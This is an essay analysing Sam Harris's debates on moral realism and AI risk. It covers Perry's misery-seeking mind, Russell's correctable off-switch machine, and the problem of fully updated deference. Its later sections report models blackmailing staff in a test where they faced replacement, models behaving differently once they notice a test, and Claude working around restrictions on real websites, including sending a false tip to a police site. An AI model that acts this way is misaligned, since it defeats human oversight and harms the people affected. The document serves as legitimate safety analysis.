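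Harris gave way on the other disputed word, "science." He used it to mean the whole effort to form justified beliefs, including a plumber's when he tests a pipe, and he called the book's subtitle, *How Science Can Determine Human Values*, an albatross. He said readers who accept moral truths but don't want to call them science were making a semantic choice. This gives up the boldest claim on the cover but doesn't affect the claim that moral truths exist, which Nagel accepted while dismissing much of the rest of the book.

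### The cases in between

In his report on the contest, Blackford asked whether universal agreement about the worst possible misery would tell people how to rank all other situations, and whether they should maximise total or average wellbeing.

If wellbeing could be measured on a scale from 0 to 10, one policy might put all ten members of a society at 5, while another put five of them at 9 and five at 2. The second policy raises the total from 50 to 55 and the average from 5 to 5.5, so anyone who maximises either figure will choose it. Someone who cares about equality, or about the people at the bottom, will choose the first. Both outcomes are far better than the worst possible misery. Harris's principle that a change is bad if it leaves everyone worse off doesn't apply here, because moving from the first policy to the second raises five people by four points and lowers the other five by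 three.

More science would not settle this, because the numbers already include every effect on wellbeing, including any resentment the inequality causes, and two people who know all of them can still disagree. Nagel argued more generally in his review that more happiness is always good and more suffering always bad, but that when interests conflict, reducing arbitrary inequality or protecting liberty may matter in ways that adding up welfare cannot fully explain. Harris's view that suffering weighs more than happiness raises the same difficulty, because a brain scan cannot show how much more it weighs.

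Harris compared such puzzles to Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove that nobody can cross a room because they must first go half the way, then half of what remains, and so on forever. People kept believing in motion, and mathematicians eventually learned to sum the series. In the same way, he thought, the puzzles about collective wellbeing cannot cast doubt on the two extremes. He is right about the extremes, but the comparison fails for the cases in between. People already knew they could cross the room, so they knew what a solution to Zeno had to show, whereas nobody knows the right answer about the two societies and so cannot check a theory against it.

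Harris gave a better reply in 2011. He conceded that some disagreements about which peak to aim for may have no resolution, but argued that there are many more ways to go wrong than right, and that the Taliban are not leading anyone towards a peak. His argument is good enough for cases like the Taliban, but most political disputes look more like the choice between the two societies.

Warren thinks the argument fails even when everyone's wellbeing moves in the same direction. He imagines an afterlife in which history's worst people live about as well as middle-class Americans, and a button that would give each of them one small misfortune, such as a mouse biting Hitler's toe or Stalin's wifi repeatedly cutting out. Everyone there would be slightly worse off, but Warren doubts the place would be morally worse. Harris can answer this because he regards the urge to punish for its own sake as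 irrational. The example of the two societies is harder for him to answer because it doesn't depend on anyone deserving anything.

### Perry's objection: a mind that seeks misery

Perry was willing to accept that the worst possible misery is objectively bad. He was still confused about what that meant for what we should do, because he could imagine evolution having produced minds that work to make everyone as miserable as possible. Harris said this was possible. He said someone could build an AI with that goal, which would be especially easy if the AI were not conscious, or a sadistic AI that enjoyed the suffering of others.

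Perry went further and imagined a mind that suffers terribly and spreads suffering anyway. He said suffering could be bad in itself without being "universally motivating for all possible minds".

Harris at first took this for the more familiar question of why anyone should care about other people's suffering. He answered that callous beings predictably get into more conflicts, fail to cooperate and miss experiences they would have enjoyed if they had been different. In his view, whether it would be good to change their moral intuitions is itself a question with an answer on the moral landscape. In 2011 he had imagined a utopia in which Kim Jong Il found that his cognac didn't taste as sweet without people starving outside the palace, and then a painless "firmware update" to change the whole species' moral intuitions. When Perry asked whether this assumed that people should do whatever leads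 to a good world, Harris said yes, and then added that Perry could drop the "should".

Perry said he was still confused about what would compel which minds, and why. Harris suggested that the problem might be semantic. He said that different minds have different utility functions, and that in the worst possible misery each mind gets whatever is worst for it. For example, a mind that loves paperclips loses all of them, while one that hates paperclips gets a great many. He defined suffering as the ultimate frustration of a mind's utility function.

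Perry saw that they disagreed here. He said a utility function is a matter of computation, separate from how a mind feels. A machine might fully satisfy a function for spreading misery, and keep going, even if the mind running that function felt wretched the whole time.

Harris replied with the example of climbing Everest. Almost every moment of the climb involves pain or fear, and the same experience would be torture if someone forced it on you. Yet the climber trains for it, dreams about it and may consider it the best thing they ever did. Harris thought Perry was imagining something similar, a mind that feels a deeper satisfaction along with its pain, and that such a mind is not in the worst possible misery. If a mind is getting what it ultimately wants, he said, it cannot be suffering the ultimate frustration of its aims.

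That last statement is true only because of how Harris has defined suffering. Perry asked whether a mind could feel terrible while its aims were being met, and Harris's definition rules that case out without showing that it is impossible. The climber example doesn't help, because the climber feels satisfied and the mind Perry described does not. Addiction may already be a small-scale example of what Perry meant, since an addict can go to great lengths for a drug that no longer gives any pleasure.

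Harris then undermined the definition himself by saying that your aunt may be far happier than Sir Edmund Hillary was, and that Hillary could never know it because he was so absorbed in climbing mountains. Hillary got what he wanted, so if he was still worse off than your aunt, then how well a life feels and how far it meets its aims are separate, as Perry had said. Harris could answer that the two differ only slightly, and that nobody who gets what they ultimately want could be utterly miserable. But he gave no reason why they couldn't differ more.

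None of this refutes Harris's moral realism. The misery of Perry's imagined mind would still be bad, and Harris could have said only that. He doesn't think moral truths need to motivate anyone, so he didn't need to show that every mind must want to escape suffering.

### Why moral truth would not make an AI good

Harris didn't conclude that moral realism is good news about AI, and the 2018 conversation shows why. The argument for that conclusion is that if there are facts about what is good, a very intelligent machine should be better than people at finding them.

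In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Harris said he considers the distinction between "is" and "ought" "ultimately specious", yet he accepted that a brilliant mind could have worthless goals. Yudkowsky thought a machine could know everything about what is good and still make paperclips. He added that such a machine needs no "ought" at all, because it deals only with questions of fact.

Harris said he would describe people the same way, because their moral questions are also questions of fact in disguise. Yudkowsky replied that the answers make people act, and that this is a fact about human minds. Learning that a policy will make others happy can move a person's lips and fingers, while the paperclip machine responds only to answers about paperclips. Harris agreed.

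This is very close to the objection Perry raised two years later, and Harris readily accepted it when Yudkowsky made it. The objection means Harris's moral theory could be entirely correct and still offer no protection. Engineers would still have to build a machine that cares about wellbeing, and a machine that merely understood wellbeing might use that knowledge to manipulate people.

### Machines that might suffer

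Perry also asked about what effective altruists call "Cause X", an important problem that they have not yet recognised as a priority. He wondered whether it might be the suffering of machines, a worry that Harris considered valid. Harris said that people tend to assume a conscious machine is impossible, although most would deny assuming it. They would worry about a machine made of living neurons, as they would about a human-chimpanzee hybrid in a laboratory, but they don't worry about a silicon machine. Ignoring the silicon machine is safe only if consciousness depends entirely on the material.

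Harris's argument has two premises. The first, which he stressed is an "if", is that consciousness results from information processing. The second is substrate independence, which he thought was already established for information processing. If both are true, engineers could build a conscious machine by accident and not know whether it was suffering. If consciousness also tends to come with intelligence, the whole industry is already heading toward building conscious machines.

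The conclusion is only as secure as the first premise. A computer that recognises faces shows that silicon can do that task, but not that the computer experiences anything. When Perry asked which theory of consciousness he favoured, Harris did not name one. Still, the premise doesn't have to be certain for the argument to work. If there is a fair chance that it is true, and companies run a great many copies of a machine, the possible suffering is very large. Perry pointed out that people in the past took part in slavery without seeing how wrong it was, and he thought factory farming was a present-day example. Harris admitted that he, like most people he talked to, found it hard to feel much about machines.

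Harris's dispute with Perry about utility functions affects how engineers could look for suffering in a machine they suspected was conscious. If suffering is the frustration of a conscious mind's aims, they could check whether the machine was achieving its aims. If Perry is right, a machine could achieve all its aims and still be miserable, so its success wouldn't show whether it was suffering.

At the end of the interview, Perry asked for a yes or no on whether bliss and wellbeing can be defined mathematically. Harris said he had no intuition either way and had never thought his theory needed such a definition. In 2011 he had answered a similar objection from the physicist Sean Carroll, who said he didn't know what a unit of wellbeing was. Harris replied that there is no unit of depression either, and that doctors manage without a precise definition of health. For example, a 30-inch vertical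 leap is no reason to see a doctor, unless you are a professional basketball player who could jump 40 inches last week.

Harris told Perry that if scientists came to understand wellbeing in the human brain, they could probably describe it mathematically for creatures like us. Machines would be harder, because a machine might behave much as people do yet be organised so differently inside that nobody could tell what it was like to be one.

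## AI in the interview, and Harris's position up to 2026

Right after they discussed machines that might suffer, Perry asked Harris about the public intellectuals who doubt that AI could end humanity. Harris attributed their doubt to a failure of imagination and bad arguments. He was concerned about where steady progress would eventually lead, and said no sane person was concerned because they expected trouble that year or the next.

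### Progress without a deadline

In the Future of Life Institute transcript, Harris imagined listing the top 200 things people do with their minds, leaving out consciousness, and checking off each one that a machine can do. Phones were already better than people at arithmetic and chess, and software could recognise faces and voices, so none of those skills requires a biological brain. Harris expected machines to master theorem-proving and programming too. He argued that if people keep making progress at any speed, they will eventually live with machines that are better than they are at every skill they cared enough about to build in.

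The checklist improves on the 2016 talk by letting Harris give each skill its own scale instead of relying on a single scale of intelligence. But a box containing a calculator, a chess program and a face recogniser still doesn't make plans. The machine Harris feared also has to combine its skills to pursue a goal, which he mentioned only in passing, as the "power to make decisions". He set consciousness aside because a machine only has to be more competent than people to threaten them.

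He again dismissed arguments about the date, and repeated Stuart Russell's comparison with an alien message, along with a newer example from Russell. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in less than 24 hours by Harris's account. Harris said a breakthrough in AI could take people by surprise in the same way.

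The story is good evidence that a leading expert can be wrong about what is possible. It is weaker evidence that a technology can arrive without warning, because Szilard had only an idea. Physicists did not discover fission until the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. Experts also err in the other direction. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion energy within two decades, but it took far longer. Bad forecasts are a reason to prepare early, but they don't show that a technology is more likely to arrive suddenly than late.

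### The dogs that invented people

Perry thought few AI researchers doubt any of this. In his experience they either attack a weak version of the argument, in which robots spontaneously turn malevolent, or they underestimate how hard alignment is and ask why anyone would release an unsafe system. Harris replied that they weren't taking seriously the prospect of independent minds more powerful than their own.

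He asked Perry to imagine that dogs had invented people to protect the interests of dogs. So far the project would look like a great success, because people are clearly more intelligent than dogs and make elaborate sacrifices for them that the dogs cannot understand. He then imagined that a disease that would kill most of humanity started jumping from dogs to people, and that killing every dog was the only way to stop it. Harris said people would do it "on a Thursday". A few owners would hold out and lose, and the dogs would never know what had happened.

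Perry answered that people would do this because they are not perfectly aligned with the values of dogs. He also thought Harris was assuming that a machine's goals change as it becomes smarter. He suggested that engineers might be able to build a mind that grows enormously while its goals stay the same. Harris said everyone had to hope for this.

Perry's objection is sound, and an argument that neither man gave supports it. A machine with the goal of protecting people can foresee that people would be worse protected if it dropped that goal, so it has a reason to keep it. A machine with a bad goal has the same reason to keep its own, so stable goals are only as good as the ones the engineers start with.

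The dog story also works if the owners' goals never change. The people who kill their dogs always cared more about their children, but nothing had forced them to choose. A dog that judged its owners by ten years of walks and dinners would have concluded that they were safe. This is a better argument than the one Harris drew from the story, because it applies to a machine that never revises its aims and passes every test its makers think of.

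Harris wanted a stronger conclusion. He said that a mind "perfectly enslaved by us for all time" could not, by definition, be more intelligent than people across the board. But in 2018 he had accepted that a brilliant mind could have almost any goal, and serving people could be such a goal. More intelligent beings can serve less intelligent ones, as parents do when they get up at night for a crying newborn.

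It does follow that people could not count on holding such a mind against its will. They would have to build one with no wish to escape. That is an engineering problem, possibly an extremely hard one, and no definition of intelligence shows that it is unsolvable. Harris made a similar argument from unpredictability, saying that dogs cannot anticipate what will interest people next. But a beginner who cannot predict a chess program's moves can still predict that they will be aimed at winning.

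### Russell's machine that accepts correction

The most promising idea Harris knew of was Russell's, a system whose ultimate value is to approximate human values more and more closely. As Harris described it, the system would listen when people said "Stop doing that", even if it became far more intelligent than they were, because nothing it could hear would matter more to it.

His paraphrase leaves out the most important ingredient, which is uncertainty. Russell wants to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which do not know for certain what those preferences are. He and three colleagues worked out the consequences in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person it works for and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. It has three options:

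- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Dropping the plan is worth 0.
- Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a well-informed person approves the good action and stops the bad one.

The machine does best by asking and then accepting the answer, even if the person switches it off. This holds in general, because if u is the value of the action, the value of asking is the average of max(u, 0), which is never lower than the average of u or than 0. Nobody has to force the machine to accept correction, because a refusal gives it information it needs.

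This assumes that the machine aims to satisfy the person's preferences, that asking does not itself lower the payoff, and that the person knows what they want and can't be manipulated. The example still holds if the person makes occasional mistakes. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than dropping the plan as long as they are wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time.

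The machine has less reason to defer to people as it learns more about them. Suppose that after years of study it is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 9.7, while asking a perfect judge is worth 9.9. If the judge is wrong more than about 2 per cent of the time, the machine does better by ignoring them. That may be harmless if the machine has understood people correctly, but if it has misunderstood what they want, it will stop listening when they most need to correct it. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference, and it is the main criticism of Russell's proposal. It also counts against Harris's version, in which the machine would go on listening however intelligent it became.

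Harris told Perry that he was not a computer scientist and had no good intuitions about whether the proposal was feasible. He also thought it was hard to decide which values to copy. In his view, people don't want a machine aligned with the Taliban or with their own ancestors, and they want to be able to revise their ethics. A machine that helped them do so might have epiphanies of its own and override theirs. Perry said that the hardest form of the problem was aiming for an idealised version of human values, which researchers call ambitious value learning. He hoped that something less ambitious would be safe enough.

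Harris went further, saying that a machine with our best interests at heart might decide to "pull the plug on everything", and that this might even be the right answer. If the machine were conscious, he said, it might matter more morally than people do. This follows from his view that there are moral facts and that people can be ignorant of them. But it conflicts with his enthusiasm for Russell's machine, whose chief merit is that people can stop it. If a machine might judge better than people whether humanity should continue, an off switch could prevent the right outcome. Harris did not resolve the conflict.

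### From the interview to 2026

Some of the guests who discussed AI on Harris's podcast in 2025 expected trouble very soon. In June, for *Countdown to Superintelligence* (Harris, 2025), he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, about "AI 2027", a forecast Kokotajlo had written with several others, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In one of its endings, AI systems that appear to be aligned cure most diseases and end poverty, then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. According to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), the forecasters gave 2027 as the most likely year when they published, though their median dates were somewhat later. In 2020, Harris had said that no sane person's concern depended on dates that close.

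Yudkowsky returned in September 2025 with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to discuss their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025). Harris defined the goal of alignment much as he had in 2020, as a superintelligence that always accepts correction and never forms interests incompatible with human wellbeing. Yudkowsky separated this into three possible goals: a machine that does exactly what people order, one that runs the galaxy on benevolent principles, and one that enjoys a good life itself. Harris wasn't sure he would accept the third, although in 2020 he had thought such a machine might be worth more than we are.

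In the *Making Sense* episode *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Harris also said he was surprised that companies had released anything useful to millions of people instead of keeping their systems off the internet. He recalled the time Yudkowsky had spent imagining an AI in a sealed box and a laboratory deciding whether to let it out, which presupposed more cautious builders. The public found out only after its release that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was in Harris's words "a proud Nazi". Yudkowsky said he had argued about the box because his opponents used to promise that AI would be kept in a fortress on the moon. He wanted to show that even careful companies would fail, and the real ones turned out to be careless. Harris revised his view of how companies behave, but he did not withdraw the idea that builders ought to keep dangerous systems offline.

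Early in 2026, Harris also discussed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl why large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, won't lead to AGI. A podcast listing for The Essential Sam Harris' *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* describes the episode.

In April 2026 Sam Harris discussed the documentary *The AI Doc* with Tristan Harris (no relation), a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, in the episode *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (Harris, 2026; transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Several arguments from Sam Harris's TED talk that he had not used with Perry came up again.

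| | 2016 talk | 2020 interview | April 2026 episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence does not require flesh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The date is irrelevant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machines may think a million times faster | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI may concentrate wealth dangerously | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rivals may race for superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes, above all the US and China |
| Main comparison | Ants on a building site | Dogs that invented people | A speaker with two weeks to plan each reply |
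| Approach to safety | A new Manhattan Project | Russell's correctable machine | How to be "slow and careful" in a race |
| Examples of AI misbehaving | None | None | Blackmail in tests, unauthorised cryptocurrency mining |

The two-week comparison explains speed better than the 20,000 years in the TED talk. Harris asked what their conversation would be like if, each time he finished a sentence, Tristan Harris had in effect two weeks to choose the next one. At a million times human speed, two weeks of human thought would take about 1.2 seconds, so the figure is right for a short remark. A conversation also requires mostly thinking, so the example avoids the laboratory delays that make the 20,000 years doubtful.

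Sam Harris said that being two months ahead in the arms race might be enough to "win the world", and that he could see why people felt they must not lose to China. Tristan Harris asked how likely it was that the winner would control what it had built. Sam Harris replied with one of Tristan Harris's earlier arguments, saying that America had won the race to build social media and asking what exactly it had won.

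The two men also discussed Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, who for years gave little credence to worries about alignment and now sounds almost as alarmed as Yudkowsky. Harris found this puzzling. He believed Hinton had changed his mind because AI suddenly seemed much closer, not because he had much new information, and he said this had "always been a non sequitur" to him.

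He is right that the arrival date of an unaligned superintelligence doesn't affect whether it would be dangerous, but wrong that it doesn't affect how much of a career to spend on the problem. If the danger is 50 years away, other people have time to learn more and solve it. Tristan Harris admitted that he had made this judgment himself. At an effective altruism conference in about 2015, he was frustrated that people cared about AI and not about social media, and he changed his mind when the capabilities arrived. In 2023 Hinton said that he, too, had changed his mind, and now thought digital minds may have an advantage over brains because thousands of copies of a program can instantly share what each has learned.

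### Theorems and programs

In September 2025 Yudkowsky told Harris that AI systems were not yet doing original mathematical research, although they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This was out of date within about a year. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic presented a faster method for solving a basic problem in logic, refuting a hypothesis that computer scientists had relied on for decades. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method with no human input.

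AI has made similar progress in programming. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. On its coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

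So Harris chose his two examples well. He gave no date, so the forecast could not have been proved wrong by 2026, but most people who agreed with it in 2020 would have been surprised to see so much of it come true in six years. The interview appeared only four days after OpenAI described GPT-3, the model that first made many researchers take large language models seriously. METR's tasks also require a system to work towards a goal for hours, the ability that Harris left off his checklist.

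None of this settles whether the machines are dangerous. A system that proves theorems might just keep proving theorems. To show that they are dangerous, Harris needs evidence about what capable systems try to do without being told to.

### Pinker, Kaplan and the evidence of danger

In April, Tristan Harris described a test in which Anthropic had placed models in a simulated company whose emails revealed a plan to replace them and contained compromising information about an employee. By his account, models from several companies resorted to blackmail between 79 and 96 per cent of the time. Anthropic later trained a model that did so much less, but models had also become better at noticing when they were being tested, which Harris called "genuinely sinister". A test designed to elicit blackmail shows that a model is capable of it, but gives little indication of how often the model would do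 it in ordinary work. If models behave better when they notice a test, even their capabilities would be harder to establish.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is more useful because it concerns real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude took actions that nobody intended, and in most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but it afterwards cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, adopting part of the isolation that Harris once took for granted.

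Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first PhDs in AI and now teaches at Stanford, gave his view the day before that report came out, in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He described a public fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity, and called it "complete and absolute nonsense". Harris could agree, since in 2020 he and Perry laughed off the idea of robots spontaneously becoming malevolent, and his argument doesn't require AI to be alive or resentful. Kaplan is more persuasive about what to do now. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, says that agents are another matter, and wants people to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and on who is liable when a product does harm. The false tip to the police is a good example of these concerns.

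Steven Pinker, the psychologist whom Harris had quoted to Perry on human progress, has a deeper objection. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his view that stories about AI takeovers project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that natural selection gave some primates a drive to dominate, but engineers have no reason to build one into a machine. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he adds that a system that turned people into paperclips would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would put it in charge.

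Pinker is probably right about dominance, but Anthropic's cases show why that is only partly reassuring. Claude got round a restriction without any lust for power, just by continuing to pursue a task when it should have stopped. Soares had made the general point to Harris with Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which needs no survival instinct to keep out of the way of a bus. Pinker's remark about stupidity has the same weakness as Harris's remark about enslaved minds. Each man defines intelligence in a way that rules out the machine he doesn't believe in, but engineers can build a machine whether or not it fits a definition.

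In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous" and gave his reasons. One reason, which Alexander quotes, is that intelligence is not a quantity that can grow without limit. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

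Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. He also noted that Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, which they soon did. Alexander has the better argument on whether the machines will keep improving. Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because it concerns what a machine can do with its intelligence. It is a good reason to doubt that any system could go from clever to unstoppable in a week.

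Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins's (2026) satirical verdict on their exchange. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated but not banned. Harris gave Perry no odds, and his argument doesn't need odds as precise as Alexander's.

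Harris's argument requires failures to become harder to correct as AI systems improve, and so far people have corrected them. Anthropic could still turn off the internet access. But the Philadelphia police waited two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip, a delay they called "unacceptable" in The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026). The model responsible was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.
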